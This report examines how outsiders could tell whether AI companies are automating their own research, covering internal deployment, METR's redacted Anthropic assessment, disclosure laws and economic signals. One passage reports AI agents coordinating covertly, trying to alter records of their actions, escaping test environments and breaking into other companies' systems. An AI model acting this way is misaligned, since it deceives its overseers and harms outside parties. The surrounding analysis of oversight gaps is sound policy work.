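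No author gives an affiliation with Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese institution. The authors include Eth and Davidson, who had already argued that an explosion was plausible, but not Narayanan or Kapoor. The paper is therefore better evidence of senior support than of sceptics changing their minds. However, the camps partly agree on what to watch. Narayanan wrote the same month that people could lose control once self-improvement becomes a fully closed loop, and that regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power.

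### Do predictions made in advance help?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. Neither group changed its view much during the study, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

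*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) was written by Kapoor and co-authors from both sides of the debate. According to a summary of the essay, they agreed that AI would probably max out existing benchmarks by 2028, and that it would still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029 unless strong AGI arrives first. Such agreement is useful for policy, but when a prediction shared by both sides comes true, it cannot show which side is right.

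Narayanan and Kapoor also made a riskier prediction, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction now looks wrong, but a defender could reply that giving to a cause you care about is not against your interests. It would have been a better test if both sides had agreed beforehand what would count for or against it.

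A more promising test is already under way. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They say the productivity gains are still too small to trigger an explosion, but they expect further automation to keep narrowing the gap. Narayanan expects no sudden change even as the share approaches 100%. The two sides disagree about what could happen, but the result may not be clear until AI is doing nearly all of the work.

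## What can outsiders see of systems used only inside a company?

Outsiders know that AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026 only because Anthropic chose to publish the figure. They could not have worked it out by using Claude. A developer's use of AI inside the company, known as internal deployment, often begins months before release, and the law requires the company to disclose very little about it.

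### Why developers use their best models first

A company can use a new model internally as soon as its training ends. Selling it takes longer, because the company has to test for misuse, build safeguards and find enough chips to serve millions of customers. Its engineers can put up with a model that is slow, expensive or sometimes erratic. Keeping the model internal also protects the company's lead, since rivals can train their own systems on a public model's answers.

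Staff can also use a model much more heavily than customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guessed that AI companies can put something like 10,000 times as much computing power into their own use of AI as ordinary users can. His figure is rough, but OpenAI's data also suggest heavy use by staff. Its median researcher uses $600 of AI a day, or about $12,600 in a month of 21 working days. The same model may therefore do things inside the company that the public never sees.

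Outsiders see less of AI's use in AI research than of most other uses. If a hospital uses AI to read scans, its patients, doctors and regulators all see some of the results. AI research produces the next model, which may not be released for months, and someone testing that model can't tell whether people or AI found the improvements in it.

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that runaway progress could happen inside a single company without anyone outside noticing. They also pointed out that governments regulate other dangerous work before there is anything to sell. For example, a laboratory needs permission to handle certain viruses even if they never leave the building.

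### How long the lead has been

Developers rarely say when their staff started using a model, but a few cases give a rough idea.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Available to the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | about 7 months |
| OpenAI's o3 | Test scores announced on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | nearly 4 months |
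| Anthropic's Mythos class | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 15 weeks |

These gaps measure different things. OpenAI must have had o3 for some time before it announced the scores, and the version it released differed slightly from the one it had tested. Anthropic used a two-step release, which Techdirt described in June 2026, so selected organisations had a Mythos model in April, about six weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

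A fair estimate for these models is about three and a half to seven months, but all three were unusually large steps. Routine updates probably reach customers sooner. But a model that a company never releases has no release date, so it can't appear in any such table.

The lead could soon grow because of a safety measure at Anthropic. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back new frontier models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. It will also wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI. If the filters take longer than that to fix, Anthropic's researchers will be working with models that nobody outside the company can try, which will make its progress harder for outsiders to follow.

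### The trend with and without unreleased models

Anthropic's public models alone didn't show whether its progress had sped up or had only jumped once, with Mythos. Mowshowitz reads the unreleased models as continuing the faster trend. Anthropic had earlier estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 times, in the document it published with a Haiku model. Including the newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times.

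On Anthropic's capability index, that is a small difference, about 26 points a year compared with 29. The unreleased models mattered more as evidence that the faster pace had continued, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

People relying on public evidence were slow to see any change. In May 2026, Todd still thought it was too early to tell, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR later measured the faster pace from a date seven months before that.

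Suppose the public always gets a model three months after the company's staff. The public trend line then has the same shape as the internal one, so outsiders do eventually see it bend. But the delay hides more progress when progress is faster. At Anthropic's old rate of about 15 index points a year, the internal model would be about 4 points ahead of the public one, and at 29 points a year, about 7 points ahead. If progress ever ran at ten times the old rate, the delay would hide as much progress as two and a half years at the old rate.

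### What METR read and what it could publish

METR avoided this delay because Anthropic let it see the scores of unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

In return, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It could state its main conclusions about risk freely but could not share most of its best evidence for them. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It said the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it thought ideal.

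The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. METR reported that it saw none strong enough to do so. Outsiders can draw a line through the published scores to check, at least roughly, the claim that Anthropic's scores have risen faster, but they can't check the claim about bottlenecks, which matters more for deciding how urgent the situation is.

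A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR noted that it was not asked to review any redactions in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had summarised its internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration without publishing them. The public version of its August report left out how close Anthropic thought it was to doubling its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its estimate of just under a factor of 2 was more likely too high than too low, but that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

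### Requests for the full report

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report on 27 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne gave the company a week to hand it over or justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the last day, when its head of UK and Ireland replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, called them serious, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. The letter gave one general reason for all the redactions rather than explaining each one.

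Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter of the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that has to judge the risk. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by a company based in San Francisco.

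The US Congress could apply more pressure, since defying one of its subpoenas can be a crime. The journalist Kelsey Piper called for one in an article titled *Subpoena Anthropic*. Mowshowitz agreed, and suggested that Congress ask for the report and everything else Anthropic and Amodei know about the subject.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for some secrecy. Records of which training methods worked, and how much computing power each needed, would save a rival months of failed experiments. People who fear a race to automate AI research have reason not to want that information to spread. Redaction rights also made the assessment possible, since few companies would open their records to an evaluator who could publish anything. Anthropic now faces pressure over a redacted report only because it agreed to an assessment, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to refuse.

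The weakness in the case is that Anthropic decides for itself what is too dangerous to publish. Outsiders could not tell a redaction that slows down a reckless competitor from one that merely protects Anthropic's profits, and White's letter gives both reasons in the same sentence. The danger of helping rivals is also a much weaker objection to showing the full report to a few people in confidence. Some risk would remain, because a parliamentary committee is not set up to guard secrets worth billions of dollars, and its members would need expert help to interpret what they read. Much of the evidence is also ambiguous, so the full report might leave MPs less certain than the summary did.

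### What the law requires

California has the most direct rules on internal use. Its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must publish a plan that includes how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months.

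The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders don't see them. SB 53 also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer deploys it, which the law defines as making it available to someone else. A company could use a model for a year to design its successor without having to publish a report on it.

SB 53's definition of risk leaves another gap. It covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, so a company could honestly report low risk while its research was going three times as fast as before. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low in mid-July, when the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

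New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and sets up a state office to oversee developers. The shorter deadline is useful for accidents, but it doesn't cover a steady acceleration in research.

The EU's AI Act could reach further, though how far is open to argument. Its duties fall on companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market. Under an introductory passage, a model does not count as placed on the market if it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are unaffected. A developer could argue that its research is internal, but a regulator could answer that AI which builds the next product is essential to it. Matteo Pistillo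 (2026) of Apollo Research set out several readings under which the Act would cover internal deployment, along with the exemptions for scientific research and pre-release development that a company could use in reply.

A developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes a threshold of training computation. Officials then know that a large model exists, but not what the company is doing with it. Under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the full report is due at about the time the model goes on sale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

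Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper compared American and European rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). They found that the rules have an unclear scope and rely on assessments at fixed points, although a company can keep changing an internal system after an assessment. Regulators also know much less than the companies do, so they may not realise there is anything to ask about.

No existing law adequately requires companies to report on the automation of AI research, the information that matters most for spotting the crunch period. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that evidence on this automation came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that the new transparency laws did not focus on it. Eight months later, Chan and colleagues reported that mandatory reporting rules either did not properly cover AI research inside companies or did not specify which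 figures to report.

### What government testers get

Britain and the United States both have government institutes that test new models, largely by agreement with the companies. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. A British minister said on 3 December, in reply to an MP's written question (*USA*, Reed and Elmore, 2026), that the government's AI Security Institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment.

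However, the institute depends on the companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute. The minister's statement may still be true of most models, but it does not describe a right of access. "Before deployment" also seems to mean before customers get the model, and the company's own researchers may have been using it for months by then.

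Testers with early access to a new model can find out whether it writes good code or designs sensible experiments. But to learn how much it is speeding up the company's research, they would need the kind of internal records that METR saw.

Officials sometimes learn about a problem from another company. In June 2026, the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic then shut off access to both models. Techdirt reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. The authorities could act fast once they had been told, but Amazon had access to the models. An outside company cannot warn officials about a model it has never been allowed to use.

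### Accidents, leaks and whistleblowers

Outsiders learned a lot about OpenAI's internal systems from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately on hacking tests coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that 51 members of Congress wrote to OpenAI in August, and to Anthropic as well because its agents had also escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems.

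If the OpenAI agents had stayed inside the company's network, outsiders might not have heard about them. SB 53 requires a developer to report when a model deceives it to get round monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first. Britain was less prepared. In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee had to ask the minister for AI what reporting requirements existed for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

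Leaks have also given the public a little warning. Fortune revealed that Claude Mythos existed in late March 2026, after Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement where outsiders could find it. That was less than two weeks before the official announcement and about a month after staff had started using the model. The draft described a big improvement in ability, but readers could not learn from it how much faster Anthropic's research was going.

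Employees are better placed than outsiders to know. When insiders at Anthropic warned in September that AI could end humanity, Washington reacted immediately. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act urgently. But without data, politicians have to decide whom to believe, and employees who supply the data risk being sued or ending their careers. In 2024, Piper revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story was published.

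SB 53 now legally protects some employees of frontier developers who go to the authorities. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer who had noticed only that research was going twice as fast might meet neither condition.

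## Would compute, investment and economic data reveal the change?

If AI took over most of AI research, outsiders might be able to tell from economic data that AI companies don't control. A company can redact a report, but it still has to buy chips, draw power from the grid and raise money, which others can observe.

People watching economic data might see no change for a long time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding a cheaper way to train a model, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI could get much better at narrow tasks without gaining broad abilities, so AI research could speed up sharply while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

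Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether AI progress could already keep speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. That would require each extra point on Epoch's capability index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and probably rising. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by about 2.4, while a 15% gain would quadruple it. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace is consistent with this, because a company can speed up with the help of people and extra chips without reaching the 15% threshold. The estimate depends on self-reports, which have been badly wrong before.

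### Chips, data centres and electricity

The most visible signs of AI's growth are construction and electricity use. Companies order chips and apply for grid connections long before they use them, so construction mostly reflects the demand they expected a few years earlier. Electricity use comes later and has many other causes, such as hot summers and electric cars. In July 2026, *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, showed that electricity generation was growing slightly faster than its historical average, while growth in total energy use was normal.

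Better software may not show up in compute, investment or economic data. Cunningham and colleagues note that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. If automated researchers made such progress twice as fast, a company could train much better models in the same building with the same power supply. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so anyone tracking only training compute would have missed it.

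Chip supply is more useful for judging how long a speed-up could last. Methods have improved as computing power has grown, and if researchers need ever more chips for their experiments, a shortage could stop the speed-up.

How a company uses its chips would be more telling than how many it has. Here is an invented example of a company whose total computing power stays the same:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
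|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | 30% |
| Running AI systems that do the company's own research | 10% | 35% |
| Training and experiments | 40% | 35% |

The company now has 3.5 times as much AI labour working on research, but its electricity bill hasn't changed. Its revenue might fall because it has fewer chips left to serve customers. Investors could then mistake the start of the crunch period for a sign that the business is in trouble.

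For this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing internal use with customer use. In a company that is simply growing, both should rise. The comparison can still mislead, since a company might need fewer chips for customers if it serves them more efficiently or if demand is weak. Companies also regard these figures as highly sensitive, and in 2024 many stopped disclosing even the computing power they used for training. The closest public substitute is OpenAI's count of its agents' working time, which measures hours rather than chips.

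Outsiders can at least see the price of renting a chip, which Todd expects to rise towards the value of the work that AI can do on it. In spring 2026 an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run roughly ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. Office workers in the United States cost about $50 an hour, so the rental price could rise a great deal if AI could fully replace them.

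Chip rental prices had been falling by about 30% a year. Todd reported that they then rose 30% in four months, the first sharp increase, which left them almost 50% above their old trend. Price data are available quickly, but they can't show who is bidding for the chips. Todd suggested that the rise might be temporary, caused by customers rushing to use new coding tools.

### Revenue, investment and the wage bill

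Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. He calculated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue roughly tripled in the first three months of 2026.

Some of the apparent acceleration in those figures comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while its rival has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at roughly those two rates. Todd therefore wanted to see whether Anthropic would keep growing as fast once it could no longer take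 customers from OpenAI.

Revenue is also a late signal. Customers can't pay for a model until the company releases it, which may be months after its researchers start using it.

Investment comes earlier because companies have to spend before they can earn. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so Wachter and Wachter infer the firms' expectations from their spending. They calculate that the spending is consistent with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

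The calculation is evidence of what executives believe, but executives can be wrong. A firm might also spend heavily because it fears losing its market to a rival, even if it doubts that AI will soon automate research. A 2.7-fold gain in one sector is also far short of an intelligence explosion.

A more specific sign would be the share of a developer's research budget that goes to computing power rather than salaries. This share should rise as AI takes over research tasks. Chan and colleagues think a company could easily calculate it, but larger training runs, wasteful use of chips or higher chip prices would also raise it. For instance, if a company spends 70% of its research budget on computing, a 30% rise in chip prices alone would lift the share to about 75%.

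The number of researchers is an even less reliable guide. Researchers become more valuable as long as some essential part of the work still needs them, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them.

### Should interest rates rise?

Bond prices react to news within seconds, so in principle they could reveal a change long before any official statistic. In a forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expectations of powerful AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

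The later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard equation:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, and it rises if they think they may not live to spend the money later. The term σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the paper's threshold for transformative AI, gives a real rate of 31%.

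The real rate would reach an unmistakable 31% only if investors were certain of the boom. If they saw a 10% chance that growth would stay at 1% for five years and then jump to 30% for the next five, the ten-year real rate would rise from 2% to only about 2.8% on the same assumptions. The rise is small because the bond would keep its full value in the other 90% of cases. A 10% chance of human extinction within the ten years would raise the rate to about 3.1%. Government deficits or central banks can easily cause changes of that size.

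Using inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. But none of those countries was expected to grow at anything like 30%, and the theory has exceptions. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth comes in different kinds. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable to them however rich they become, so they would have no reason to save less.

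Other economists expect an even stronger effect on interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that a household's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour it controls. People would therefore compete for wealth before then, which could push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%.

A more basic problem with relying on bond traders to notice the crunch period first is that most of them know only what the companies publish, so they can't price in an acceleration they haven't heard about. Interest rates might show that investors had come to believe the public evidence, but they are a poor way to detect an acceleration that companies keep secret.

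### What investors have done

Investors seem to respond to AI news, but not in the direction the simple theory predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked at US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

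Under the simplest model, the fall in yields after the average release means that investors expected consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or saw less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. But Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors became more optimistic. For example, yields could fall if the gains from AI went to wealthy households that save most of their income and buy safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that falling yields have to mean lower growth expectations. AI-driven growth could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If good news about AI can push yields either up or down, a change in yields is weak evidence about AI on its own.

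Real rates rose substantially over 2026. The US ten-year real yield reached 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and late September came from the real rate, not expected inflation. Chow and colleagues told people to watch for such a rise, and 2.91% is close to the rate in the invented example with a 10% chance of a boom.

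Bond yields can rise for many ordinary reasons. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported in August that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had already sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was also heading for a deficit of $1.9 trillion, investors expected central banks to raise rates, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. AI was therefore pushing up rates partly because companies were borrowing to build data centres, and that borrowing would push up rates whether or not the data centres ever automated any research.

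A fall in AI shares in early November gave economists a way to separate these causes. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argued that if AI borrowing had been driving up long-term yields, they should have fallen when investors began to worry about tighter rules for data centres. Yields barely moved, which Brooks took as evidence that government debt was to blame. This test covered only one week, but later events also fit badly with the idea that investors were expecting an AI boom. Inflation-linked bonds lost 1.91% in November as investors grew more worried about slower growth, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a Chinese report on bond markets. Such a bond's real yield rises when its price falls, so real rates went up while people were becoming gloomier about the economy.

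METR published its report on Anthropic in the same week that AI shares fell and long-term yields barely moved. If investors had taken the report as a sign of imminent explosive growth or catastrophe, yields should have jumped, according to the theory.

AI share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but it would also bring higher interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Fear of extinction would lower share prices too. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by AI agents under a Federal Reserve economist's direction, adds that people may buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income. A high price could therefore reflect fear of losing income as well as optimism.

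### Nordhaus's tests

In 2021, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked whether economic data showed that a "singularity" was approaching, after which improvements in information technology would make economic growth keep accelerating. In his model, this happens if computers and software can easily replace workers and keep improving quickly. Almost all income then goes to the owners of capital. Because people can use capital to produce more capital, growth no longer depends on the supply of workers and keeps speeding up. Nordhaus derived six tests from this model, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has updated some of them.

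| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's reading, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear | Not tracked; hard to measure |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not tracked; could go either way |
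| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss a growing part of productivity growth | No | Not tracked yet |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because even the two positive trends would need about a century to reach it. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant objected that the paper relied on fairly little recent data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. Extending a slow trend is also a poor way to predict a sudden break from it.

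Stanford's 12 indicators include new ones such as interest rates and electricity. In July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab calls evidence mild when an indicator is above the 80th percentile of the values expected from data up to 2019, and strong when it is above the 95th. That put six indicators above the 80th percentile, whereas chance alone would put two or three there if nothing had changed. However, the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a trend that was already rising before modern AI still counts. Both of the strong indicators were continuing trends of this kind. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

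These tests would probably detect the crunch period too late anyway. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year only when capital receives about 80% of all income. AI would have to transform most of the economy before that happened, whereas the crunch period could start inside a single company.

### Productivity and jobs

Productivity figures are slow to show the effects of a new technology because firms need time to reorganise around it, as factory owners did with electricity, and statisticians need time to get the numbers right. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the US government had cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Since output had kept growing, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity had risen about 2.7% that year, nearly double the average of the past decade. He thought the US was moving from a phase of investing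 in AI to a "harvest phase".

Others doubt that AI caused the rise in productivity. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that output per hour also rises when firms shed the extra workers they kept on after a downturn. Growth in capital had also slowed, which would be odd if investment were driving a boom.

AI use also looks too limited to explain most of the rise. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported that the share of working hours involving generative AI grew from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made those hours 30% more productive, the increase in use would add about 0.5% to output per hour, compared with the extra 1.3 percentage points Brynjolfsson was trying to explain. As of July, the Stanford lab he directs saw no break in productivity growth.

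The evidence on young workers is mixed too. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests that something other than AI was reducing it.

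Even clear job losses would mainly show that employers had adopted models already on sale. AI that is no use for research could still allow employers to cut many junior jobs.

### Which signals could come first?

The earliest signals would probably be AI developers shifting computing power from customers to their own AI researchers, and research spending from salaries to computing. Rental prices for chips could also move early if developers competed for the same supply. Interest rates could move before official statistics, but only after other evidence had persuaded investors. Revenue, productivity and employment data can mostly just confirm that AI has already spread through the economy. Chan and colleagues warn that even the early signals might barely move when AI takes over the last task holding research back.

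A combination of signals would be much harder to explain away. Suppose a developer's models were improving twice as fast as before, while its human research staff and total computing power grew at their old rates. Suppose it was also moving chips from paying customers to its own AI researchers, even though the rental price of chips was rising. Faster growth in staff or computing power could not explain the faster progress. Weak demand would probably not explain the shift away from customers, because it should push rental prices down. A company that was only tuning its models to do well on tests would have little reason to give up so much revenue.

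The company's executives might still be making an expensive mistake if their AI improves quickly on narrow tasks and then gets stuck. But an official who saw all of these signs together would have good grounds to demand the company's internal research records. At present, outsiders can see the rental price and, once a model is released, its test scores. The figures on staff, spending and chip use are mostly in the company's own accounts.

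## Who gains from overstating or understating how close it is?

Almost everyone who speaks about AI progress, from company heads to presidents, gains or loses from what others believe about it. People who can't see a developer's accounts have to decide how much to trust what its executives say.

A listener can weigh a statement like any other evidence, by how much likelier the speaker was to make it if it is true. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that a company is close to automating its research at 30%, and the company may or may not announce that it is close:

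| | Would announce if true | Would announce if false | Outsider's estimate after an announcement | Outsider's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company enjoys the publicity | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Company could be ruined by a false claim | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

Outsiders learn almost nothing from an announcement that a company would make whether or not it was true. They learn far more when a false announcement would hurt the company more than a true one. Letting an evaluator read the company's records helps because it mainly hurts a company that has exaggerated. Spending money on the announcement isn't enough, since a full-page advertisement costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one.

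### What securities law adds

If a company sells shares with a prospectus that misstates or omits something important, American law lets buyers who lose money sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

Hiding good news can also be illegal, because it can lead investors to sell their shares for too little. In April 1964 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur played down rumours of a rich ore find in Canada, then announced the find four days later. An appeals court ruled in 1968 that a company could break the law by misleading investors in this way. A listed AI company that played down a breakthrough in automating research would face a similar legal risk.

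A prospectus therefore deserves more trust than a speech, but some parts deserve more than others. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Listing a risk protects a company from being sued for leaving it out, so a lawyer would recommend the warning however worried the executives were. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the length of the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic still played down the danger to sound like a normal company. He also read the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. Since investors could sue over an invented plan, that is good evidence that Anthropic is trying to automate AI research,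 but not that it will succeed.

This law protects only investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus addressed to the public. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale.

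### Are the warnings marketing?

A developer that seems close to automating AI research looks more attractive to investors and potential employees. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, which warned that AI might soon improve itself without much human involvement. The Miami Herald pointed out the timing and noted that OpenAI was preparing its own confidential filing.

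Fortune (2026) described Anthropic as urging an industry-wide pause, but the Miami Herald quoted a weaker request, that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. A company gives up very little by asking for such an option.

In September, Anthropic's head of alignment research, Evan Hubinger, said publicly that there was no plan for the danger he feared. The State of AI, a small news site, argued that no bank selling a company's shares would want that headline just before meeting investors. It also noted that many headlines left out his caveat that the risk from current models was low and that his worry was about future models capable of self-improvement. Neither the warning nor the caveat is likely to have been chosen as marketing.

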